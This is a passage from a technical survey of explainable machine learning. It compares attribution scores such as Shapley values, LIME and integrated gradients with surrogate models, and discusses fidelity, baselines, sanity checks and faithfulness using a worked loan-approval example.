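| Gradient × input | That rate times the fact's value | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.42, 0.42, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the output's rise when all the facts increase together | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.44, 0 |
| Removal | Change in the decision without this fact | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | Average change in the decision when this fact is added | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

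The gradient methods use the network's output, because a decision that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. The last two methods use the decision, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

For the applicant with all three facts, changing any one to "no" leaves two, and the network still approves, so every removal score is 0. The Shapley values come from adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order, to an applicant with none. The second fact added always changes the decision, and each fact comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a value of 1/3.

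For the applicant with only the first two facts, removing either one leads to refusal, so both get a removal score of 1. Residence is already "no", so removing it changes nothing and it gets 0. When the facts are added one at a time, the decision changes once both of the first two are present. Each of them is the later one in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Both kinds of score are correct. The zeros mean that the first applicant would still be approved after losing any one of the three facts. Someone could easily think they mean that the facts don't matter, when losing two would lead to refusal. The Shapley values show that the three facts share the credit equally, but they don't show that any two would be enough.

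Neither set of scores is enough to identify the lender's rule. An applicant with all three facts gets Shapley values of 1/3 each whether the rule requires one fact, two or three. Removal scores of 0, 0, 0 mean the rule doesn't require all three facts, but it could require one or two, or the lender could approve everybody. The last two rows of the second applicant's column would also be the same for a lender who required steady income and no missed payments and ignored residence. The two lenders would disagree about anyone who has long residence and just one of the other two facts.

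### Choosing what "absent" means

The Shapley values for the second applicant were +1/3, +1/3 and −1/6 when the comparison was with the average of all eight rows. When the comparison is with someone who has nothing, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, even though the network and the applicant are the same. Short residence counts against this applicant in the first comparison but makes no difference in the second.

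Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method contains choices of this kind and that studies should report them. The baseline may be all zeros, the average case, a sample of real cases or something tailored to the data, such as a blurred image. When the missing values come from real cases, researchers can draw them without regard to the remaining features or draw only values that fit those features. The first method can produce impossible cases, such as the 19-year-old with thirty years at one address that TREPAN might also have generated. The second is more realistic but harder to estimate. The two methods agree only when the features are independent of one another.

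Some data, such as heart recordings, have no natural "off" state. Earlier methods replaced a stretch of the recording with a flat line or noise. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of replacement often dominates the explanation, and their method instead generates a plausible signal for that stretch.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

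The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A gradient takes one backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every combination of features, and even a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 calls.

### LIME and KernelSHAP: scores read off a student

LIME gets its scores from a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the network near one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the steps. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then trains the surrogate, or student, on the network's outputs.

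In the standard version the student is a linear model, g(z) = φ<sub>0</sub> + Σ φ<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>, where z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature i keeps its original value and 0 if the program has replaced it. In a photograph, a feature is a patch of pixels, and replacing it means painting it with the average of its surroundings. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ<sub>z</sub> π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]<sup>2</sup> + Ω(g),

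where f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients φ<sub>i</sub> are the scores that the user sees.

LIME's designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice turns the same regression into a calculation of Shapley values, and called the result KernelSHAP. The penalty disappears, and with M features, of which |z| are present, the weight becomes

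π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|)],

where C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, so the student has to match the network exactly in those two cases.

For the loan applicant with all three facts, the two exact matches require φ<sub>0</sub> = 0 and φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> + φ<sub>3</sub> = 1. The other six combinations each have weight 1/3. For a single fact, the network's output is 0, so the error is φ<sub>i</sub>. For a pair, the output is 1, so the error is 1 minus the pair's two coefficients, which equals the third. The regression therefore minimises the sum of the squared coefficients while keeping their total at 1, and the solution is 1/3 each, as before.

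But the regression also produces a student that makes predictions. It outputs 2/3 for any two facts and 1/3 for any one, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it agrees with the lender on all eight applicants. This agreement is partly luck, because a lender who required only one fact, or all three, would yield the same coefficients and the same student, which would be wrong about three applicants in eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure local fit by R<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative for a student that does worse than always predicting the average. Over the eight combinations, R<sup>2</sup> is 0.67 for the real lender and −0.90 for either of the others. Because the three scores are the same for all these lenders, telling the cases apart requires keeping the student and testing it.

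LIME alters its copies of the input at random, so a second run may produce different scores. The results also depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list more than a dozen variants that try to improve on LIME. Most keep the linear student, but some train a local tree, which can supply rules as well as scores. Their own variant starts from an ordinary tree and adjusts it with gradients, much as Frosst and Hinton trained their soft trees. On several benchmarks, it fitted the network's local behaviour better than the usual students did.

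### Networks that learn to produce scores

Computing each explanation from scratch is slow, so some researchers train a second network to produce attributions directly. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *What You See is What You Classify*. Their explainer network takes a photograph and outputs one mask for each class, marking the pixels that matter for that class. The classifier's weights stay frozen. Training rewards the explainer when the classifier still recognises the right classes from the marked pixels alone, and when it is highly uncertain about what the picture shows once those pixels are removed. It also rewards small, smooth masks. After training, a single pass through the explainer produces masks for all the classes.

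"Right" here means correct according to the data's labels. Stalder and colleagues used these labels instead of the classifier's own answers because they assumed that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training images. They note that the classifier's own predictions may be the better choice when it makes many errors. In a case like the barn that a classifier labels "flagpole", training with the data's labels would reward a mask that brings out the barn.

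Menadjiev and colleagues trained a network to reproduce their Shapley-type scores for heart recordings and other signals. It ran about 1,000 times faster than the full calculation and worked well on real data, but was less reliable on synthetic signals with little structure.

Explainers of this kind are students in one sense, since they learn from a teacher network's behaviour, but they learn to score an input. Neither predicts what the teacher will decide about a new case, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' students learned from attributions and had to make that prediction.

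### The randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement for attributions. A saliency map used to look for faults in a network must depend on what the network has learned, which is stored in its weights. If the map barely changes when random numbers replace the weights, it is no use for finding faults.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of several image networks layer by layer, beginning at the output. Gradient maps changed a great deal, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In a second test, a network memorised shuffled training labels. Guided backpropagation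 still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the labels no longer had anything to do with the digits.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of a bird remained visible in the pictures, which showed only the size of each score and not its sign. Both formulas multiply by the pixel's value (or its distance from the baseline), so traces of the image remain whatever the weights are. A user could easily take the outline as proof that the network had recognised the bird.

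Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but dispute that the experiments show guided backpropagation doesn't. Standard test images usually contain one centred object. A correct map for a trained network highlights that object, and the map for an untrained network may highlight it too, because the image contains little else. The two maps then look alike because of the test images rather than the method.

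To test these explanations, they designed tasks where only part of the image matters. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so the method responds to the weights in some tasks. The warning from Adebayo and colleagues still holds for ordinary photographs, because a user could not tell a trained network's map from an untrained one's.

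The tests also depend on what counts as a similar map. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting network and compares the trained network's explanations with those of networks with random weights. As a control, it also compares the random networks' explanations with one another. The trained network's explanations resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other, and they had almost nothing in common with the spatial pattern of the input, so integrated gradients clearly passes in this setting.

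Failures also need careful interpretation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that a method called SplitLRP produced almost identical maps after the last three layers of an image network were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. According to the paper, this happens because the final layers' weights have little influence on the scores the method passes back. This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't show whether the maps depend on earlier layers.

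Passing proves little by itself, because a program that scored the pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed for its random number generator, would also pass. Researchers therefore use other checks, such as deleting the highest-scoring features and measuring how far the output falls.

### When scores are no better than a guess

People often read a positive score as a sign that more of the feature would help, and a score near zero as a sign that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe in general. Their argument has these premises:

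1. A user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved within some range around its present value, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower it.
2. The user has only the scores for the present input.
3. The scores are complete, so they add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. They are also linear. This means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
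4. The feature can take many values, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
5. The network could be any member of a rich class, which allows any behaviour inside the range together with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it.

From these premises it follows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some network in the class has both.

An example with a single feature, income, shows why. Suppose a network's output is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.6 at the applicant's income. Completeness fixes the score at +0.4. The output may have risen steadily and still be rising, so that earning more would raise it further, or it may have climbed to 0.8 and now be falling, so that earning more would lower it. The score is the same in both cases because it depends on the outputs at the two end points, not on the slope at the applicant's income.

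The theorem puts this in terms of a test that uses the scores to choose between two possible behaviours. The test's sensitivity and specificity are its success rates for each behaviour, taken at the network where it does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both, so no use of the scores can guarantee anything better.

The theorem doesn't cover the loan network's three yes/no facts, since each has only two values. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. It doesn't cover plain gradients either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these gradients reveal whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in the input. The theorem doesn't show that the scores divide the difference from the baseline incorrectly.

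The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. So the theorem describes ordinary networks fairly well for these two questions.

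The proposed remedy is to query the network directly. For ten features, and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the cases where changing the features by 5% moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. Attribution would then rely on queries to the network, as surrogates do.

### How simple the network has to be

Later work examines what a user must already know about the network for scores to be useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of cases that the prediction alone had left possible. This is a weak requirement, since a restriction in a tiny neighbourhood is enough to meet it. SHAP still fails to meet it for decision trees unless their depth has a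 known limit. Gradients fail for linear functions with tiny wiggles added, because a wiggle can give the function any slope at the point in question. They meet the requirement if the gradient cannot change too quickly.

So the same scores can be informative about one network and worthless about another, and the scores alone don't show which case applies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever provides an explanation should supply the missing information on an explanation card. In one example, a refused loan applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have led to approval. The applicant also learns from the card that this holds for any larger amount, provided that they don't open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the result. A card for SHAP covers how stable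 the scores are and whether they connect to the prediction. The loan card is useful because its additions are local rules, which the applicant can use to work out what the model would decide in nearby cases.

Features that carry the same information cause a different problem. If income and spending rise and fall together, one network may rely on income while another, equally accurate, relies on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in this situation, no ranking can be faithful to each network, stable across networks, and able to order every pair of features. Averaging the scores over many networks makes them stable but leaves such features tied. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a related result from 93,510 comparisons, in which models with equivalent predictions often had quite different attributions, especially when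 one was a tree and the other a linear model. A lender's choice between two equally accurate models may therefore change the reasons applicants are given.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that a network may never compute anything like a contribution for each feature, so any scores assigned afterwards are rationalisations. They propose networks that compute a coefficient for each input feature, multiply the feature by it, and add up the products, which makes the scores part of the calculation. Their objection is strong against presenting Shapley values as a record of the network's reasoning, but it has less force against the claim that these values divide up a difference between outputs, which is true by definition.

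Surrogates and attributions compare as follows:

| | Surrogates | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What would the network decide about this case or another one? | How much did each feature contribute to this output, compared with a baseline? |
| Scope | All inputs, or the neighbourhood of one input | One input |
| Access needed | The network's answers to queries | Gradients for gradient methods; answers alone for removal, Shapley values and LIME |
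| Cost | Often thousands of queries and a round of training, then almost nothing per question (a local surrogate needs this for each case) | Paid for each input: one backward pass for a gradient, 20 to 300 calls for integrated gradients, up to 2<sup>n</sup> for exact Shapley values |
| Typical failure | The student is too simple, or learned from the wrong cases, and disagrees with the network | The scores depend on the baseline, and users wrongly infer what would happen if a feature changed |

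## Fidelity: how often a simpler model agrees with the network

To calculate a surrogate's fidelity to the network, someone has to choose how to compare their answers and which inputs to compare them on.

### Measuring agreement

For class labels, fidelity is the rate of agreement. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes it as

fidelity = 1 − Prob<sub>x∈X</sub>[f<sub>R</sub>(x) ≠ f<sub>N</sub>(x)],

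where f<sub>N</sub>(x) is the class the network gives to input x, f<sub>R</sub>(x) is the class the extracted rules give, and X is the test set. Accuracy has the same formula, with the correct class h(x) in place of f<sub>N</sub>(x). A student that copies its teacher and labels the barn "flagpole" gains fidelity and loses accuracy.

When both models output probabilities, the usual measure is the mean squared disagreement. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it as

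D<sub>μ</sub>(g, f) = E<sub>X∼μ</sub>[(g(X) − f(X))<sup>2</sup>],

where f is the network, g is the surrogate, and μ is the *evaluation distribution*, the population of inputs on which someone compares them. Lower values mean closer agreement. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, D would be the extra squared error that a forecaster would make, on average, by using the surrogate instead.

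For regression, where the output is a quantity such as a price, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses

R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))<sup>2</sup>] / Var(f(x)).

A surrogate that does no better than always giving the network's average output scores 0.

The three measures can give quite different impressions of the same student. Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and a student looks only at income. It does best by outputting 0.72 for applicants with a steady income and 0.28 for everyone else, the network's average outputs for the two groups. With a cut-off of 0.5, it agrees with the network on six of the eight kinds of applicant, or 75%. Its mean squared disagreement is 0.12, and its R<sup>2</sup> is only 0.28.

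Readers also have to check whether higher or lower scores are better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average difference between the surrogate's predictions and the original model's, so a lower score means closer agreement.

### Several rules that all score 100%

The 75% depends on all eight kinds of applicant being equally common. Suppose that, in the lender's records, nobody with a steady income has missed a payment and everybody without one has. Only four kinds of applicant remain, and the network approves the two with a steady income and refuses the two without. On these records, "approve if income is steady" has a fidelity of 100%.

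Other rules do equally well:

| Rule for approval | Fidelity on the records | Agreement on all eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three facts | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| Steady income | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| No missed payments | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| Both steady income and no missed payments | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| Either steady income or no missed payments | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| Both of these, or exactly one of them with a short residence | 100% | 4 of 8 |

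The records determine the answers for four rows of the loan table and leave the other four open. Those four can be filled in 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 ways, so 16 different rules have 100% fidelity on the records. The last rule in the table is wrong about every kind of applicant missing from the records.

Querying the network would distinguish between these rules, although a larger set of similar records would not. Asking about one of the missing kinds of applicant eliminates half of the candidate rules, and four such queries leave only the correct one.

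How much the tie among the 16 rules matters depends on what the user wants to know. If income and payment record always go together, any of the rules will predict every future decision correctly. But an applicant with a steady income may ask what would happen after a missed payment, and the records contain no such case.

Near-ties also occur with real data. Burger trained linear students, of the kind LIME uses, to imitate a classifier near each of 250 people in a US census dataset. Some students learned from nearby real records, and others from the same records with the values in some or all of the columns shuffled. Shuffling changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger drew a fresh sample of real records. But the average disagreement with the classifier stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Two students can therefore imitate the classifier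 equally well but differ on which feature matters most.

When many surrogates fit about equally well, the person presenting one has some freedom to choose among them. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) warn in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a surrogate can make a system look fairer than it is.

### What an average hides

Fidelity is an average, so it mostly reflects common cases. If the two kinds of applicant that the income rule gets wrong make up 2% of the lender's customers, the rule's fidelity is 98%. If the lender opens a branch in a town where they make up 30%, fidelity there is 70%, although neither the rule nor the network has changed.

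The same thing can happen around a single input. A local surrogate's score usually covers a neighbourhood, most of which may be some distance from the input the surrogate is meant to explain. Burger showed this with a small network that classified points in a plane. For each of 50 points close to the network's decision boundary, Burger generated 3,000 random variations, trained a simple logistic student on the network's answers, and tested it on another 4,500.

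| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 |

The simpler model disagreed with the network about twice as often near the explained point as it did overall, because the overall figure mostly reflects inputs further away. Training the simpler model on the network's probabilities instead of its class labels made almost no difference. This was one small experiment on artificial data, and Burger chose points where the network was undecided. It therefore shows that the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

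An average can also hide disagreement on the small group of cases that the network gets wrong. If a network is right 95% of the time, a student could reproduce none of its errors and still have a fidelity of 95%. That student would be useless for debugging the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) therefore measures fidelity separately on the test cases that the network gets wrong. Its own method extracts rules from the network that match every answer by design. On some datasets, even a shortened version of its rule list reproduced the network's errors better than TREPAN did.

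One remedy is to report fidelity for each part of a surrogate. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) point out in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* that a single test-set figure gives the average rate of disagreement but doesn't show whether the tree will match the network on a particular case. Their method estimates fidelity at every leaf of the tree. TREPAN also estimates fidelity at each node, to decide where to grow the tree next, but estimates made from a tree's own training data tend to be too high. Johansson and colleagues hold back a third of the training data to correct these estimates.

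Each corrected estimate is a range. The method calculates one end by assuming that the network would answer "yes" for a new case, and the other by assuming that it would answer "no". The range is wide when there is little data. In one application, a tree imitated a network that predicted whether a molecule would block an enzyme involved in human metabolism. Some leaves were almost certain to match the network, while others had low estimates or wide ranges. A chemist could rely on the tree's explanation only for molecules in the first group of leaves.

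For local surrogates, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends stating how the neighbourhood was defined and what share of test cases had an acceptable local fit.

### High compared with what?

Suppose the loan network approves 95% of a lender's applicants. A student model that approves everyone would have 95% fidelity despite having learned nothing. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows how an uninformative student would score.

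For class labels, a common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would match if each ignored the input but still gave each answer at its usual rate. The student that approves everybody gets a kappa of 0. On the full loan table, the income rule agrees with the network 75% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, so its kappa is 0.5. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that can replace networks that make predictions from tables of data. It requires a kappa of at least 0.8 and sets separate requirements for accuracy and for how well a rule tracks the network's probabilities.

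Burger's version for probabilities, Target-Model Skill, is 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f), where r is a reference predictor chosen in advance. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse. R<sup>2</sup> is the special case in which the reference always gives the network's average output. In the experiment with points in a plane, the reference was a constant, and the students scored 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the explained point. The correction therefore widened the gap, and showed that the students were only modestly better than a constant near that point.

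Two models can also agree just because both are good at the task. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, the 55% that both get right and the 5% that both get wrong. The middle and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, because their errors cover at most 30% of cases. The middle model therefore has higher fidelity to the strongest than the weakest does, even though neither learned anything from the strongest.

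To test whether a student agrees with its teacher only because both are generally competent, Stanton and colleagues train a second student in the same way on a different teacher's answers. If the second student agrees with the first teacher about as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence. In their image experiments, students of the wrong teacher often did nearly as well as students of the right one. A tree extracted from an accurate network could be compared in the same way with a tree extracted from another network trained on the same data. Without this check, a fidelity of 90% might show very little that is particular to this network, because any competent model might agree with it about as often.

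### Inputs that could not exist

Local surrogates learn from altered copies of an input, some of which may be impossible, and researchers often test the surrogates on copies made the same way. Burger checked for impossible copies using five numerical features from the census data: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variations by adding Gaussian noise. About 73% of the variations broke a physical constraint, usually because capital gain or capital loss was negative.

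When someone's capital gain and capital loss are both zero, random noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, with 73.2% of variations breaking a constraint, compared with 72.9% for independent noise. Drawing complete records from similar real people produced no violations.

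The 73% is specific to these features. With a different set of six features, including occupation and marital status but not capital gains, LIME's own sampling method broke a physical constraint in only 0.2% of cases.

An input can also be possible but very unusual. Preserving correlations does help avoid such inputs. Burger used a medical dataset in which the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei rise and fall almost perfectly together. Independent noise produced unusual combinations 66% of the time, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation.

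A fidelity score calculated on impossible records, such as people with negative capital losses, is weak evidence of how often a surrogate agrees with the network on realistic applicants. A surrogate trained on such records may still be accurate, and testing the network on them is reasonable for someone who wants to know how it handles corrupted data.

### The conflict between fidelity and accuracy

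The 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle led researchers to judge extracted rules by fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou showed that fidelity and accuracy can conflict, because when the network gets a test case wrong, the rules can agree with it only by giving the same wrong answer.

If a network misjudges 10 of 100 applicants, a student that copies every decision has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A student that corrects all ten errors has a fidelity of 90% and an accuracy of 100%. One that copies five of the errors and corrects the other five scores 95% on both measures, but it still misjudges five applicants and can't be relied on to show where the network goes wrong.

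Zhou argues that researchers should choose between two goals, and judge rules only by accuracy if they want an accurate model that people can read, or only by fidelity if they want to understand the network. Under the first goal, the network is only a tool for building the readable model. Under the second, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they must differ from it somewhere. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, agrees that there is no coherent halfway point, and notes that many researchers still mix the two measures. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies Zhou's distinction to models made up of many decision trees, and finds that existing work on extracting rules from them mostly aims for accuracy.

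Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on cases the network gets wrong. On all other cases, a student that matches the network is also right, so a poor student of a good network can improve on both measures for some time. This is why TREPAN's trees could have high fidelity and also be more accurate than trees trained directly on the data.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still lose what made the network worth using. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and an ordinary linear model to the real costs.

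| Model | R<sup>2</sup> on the real costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92, but it predicted the real costs worse than the plain linear model did. The network predicted them better than the linear model because it captured patterns that no linear formula can express, so no linear surrogate could have reproduced that gain, however high its fidelity. Those patterns accounted for a small part of the variation in the network's outputs, so the surrogate could miss them and still have high fidelity. It did worse than the plain linear model because it also copied some of the network's errors. This is one network on one dataset, and another network with different errors might have a surrogate that scores closer to 0.78.

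Another problem when a network controls something is that a rare mistake can have serious consequences. Bewley describes an experiment with decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the programs' actions on test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Bewley also points out that the fidelity of a controller's student depends on whether it is measured on situations the network reaches, situations the student reaches, or a selection of important ones. VIPER uses situations the student reaches, which is sensible if the tree will replace the network. If the tree is meant to explain the network, Bewley by default tests it on situations the network reaches.

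### Students that could match the teacher but don't

A small tree often disagrees with a network because the tree is too simple. Stanton and colleagues ruled out this cause by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher and training it on the teacher's probabilities. This student was also an unreadable network, but it could match the teacher perfectly, so any disagreement had to have another cause.

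On handwritten digits, with a small network and plenty of examples, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after researchers added synthetic images to the student's training data. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

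The student had not learned to match the teacher even on its own training images. With a smaller network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. The trained student still disagreed substantially with the teacher when it started a quarter of the way, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when it started three eighths of the way. Weights that match the teacher always exist in this set-up, but ordinary training from a random start does not reach them.

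*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) had found that small students imitated the largest teachers worst, and attributed this to a mismatch in capacity. Both explanations can be true, since a small student may lack the capacity and also be hard to train. Low fidelity therefore does not prove that the network is too complicated for a given kind of readable model, because a better search might find a closer match. Decision-tree programs, for example, usually choose one split at a time and never reconsider it. Vidal and Ferry report that searching for the best tree as a whole can improve accuracy by a few percentage points, and suggest using the same methods with the teacher's answers as the labels.

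The experiments also show Zhou's conflict. When the teacher was a single network, students trained on few images were more accurate than their teacher, and adding images raised their fidelity but lowered their accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than any student, adding images raised both fidelity and accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites these results to support its claim that a student's disagreement with its teacher can fall while its error on the task does not.

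### Outside the familiar data

A surrogate is most valuable in situations nobody has tested yet, where a good fidelity score is also least informative. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They simplified one part of a network, as researchers do to inspect it, rather than training a student. They then checked whether the simplified copy still behaved like the original.

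The first task was to close brackets correctly. Training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open, which it does by comparing vectors that represent positions in the string. The researchers replaced these 32-dimensional vectors with versions that kept only the few most prominent dimensions.

With four dimensions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This was enough for familiar patterns, but the original network needed finer detail for new ones.

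A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the network use only the highest-scoring position, instead of spreading its attention over several as it normally does. This version matched the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting than in training, where it did slightly better. A person studying it would have overestimated how well the original network handles deep nesting.

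In a second task, networks trained on Java functions predicted the next character of code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps appeared where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component cut agreement on those predictions to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, so unfamiliar data doesn't always reduce agreement. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

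Eshbaugh found a related problem with house prices in California, after training a network and its linear surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity, measured by R<sup>2</sup>, was about 0.65 in those areas and fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth it was again about 0.65, but there the surrogate predicted real prices better than the network did, although it had been clearly worse in the middle range. Checking fidelity alone would have revealed the problem in the poorest areas but not the network's decline in the richest.

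For some models, researchers can prove agreement instead of estimating it from samples. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that turns a group of decision trees into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input, so no evaluation distribution is needed. However, even checking whether a given tree matches a given group of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The resulting tree may also be too large to read. Researchers can make the task easier by requiring an exact match only on plausible inputs, but someone then has to decide which inputs are plausible. A lender might leave out applicants with both a steady income and a missed payment because its records contain none.

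## Faithfulness: whether an explanation reflects how the network decides

A surrogate that matches the network on every possible input has perfect fidelity, but it may still reach its answers in a different way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its prediction from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people.

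### Explanations that only sound right

A program can learn to write explanations from examples of reasons that people have given. These explanations will usually sound sensible, but nothing in this training connects them with what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the account and the decision has legal consequences.

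They conclude that nobody can measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. Anyone who already knew how the network worked wouldn't need an explanation, and everyone else can only judge whether it sounds right. Comparing explanations with the correct answers has a similar flaw, because the explanation of a mistake should reflect the mistake. For example, a faithful explanation of why a classifier labelled a barn "flagpole" might look absurd.

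An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the network's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. Yet the highlights would not reflect how the network reached its answers.

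Saliency maps can mislead in a similar way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a map of the evidence that a photograph contains a Siberian husky and another of the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The husky map looks reasonable on its own, but the two maps are essentially the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, so readers may believe it explains why the network chose that label over others.

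### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose two lenders use different networks that output only a decision. The *counting network* has one hidden unit, which adds up the three facts (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the network approves anyone whose total is at least 1.5. The *pairs network* has three hidden units, one for each pair of facts. A unit switches on when its two facts add up to at least 1.5, and the network approves anyone whose facts switch on at least one unit.

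Both networks reproduce the loan table exactly, and the table covers all eight possible inputs, so querying them cannot distinguish them. The rules "at least two of the three facts" and "any of the three pairs" both have 100% fidelity to both networks, but each rule describes the process inside only one of them.

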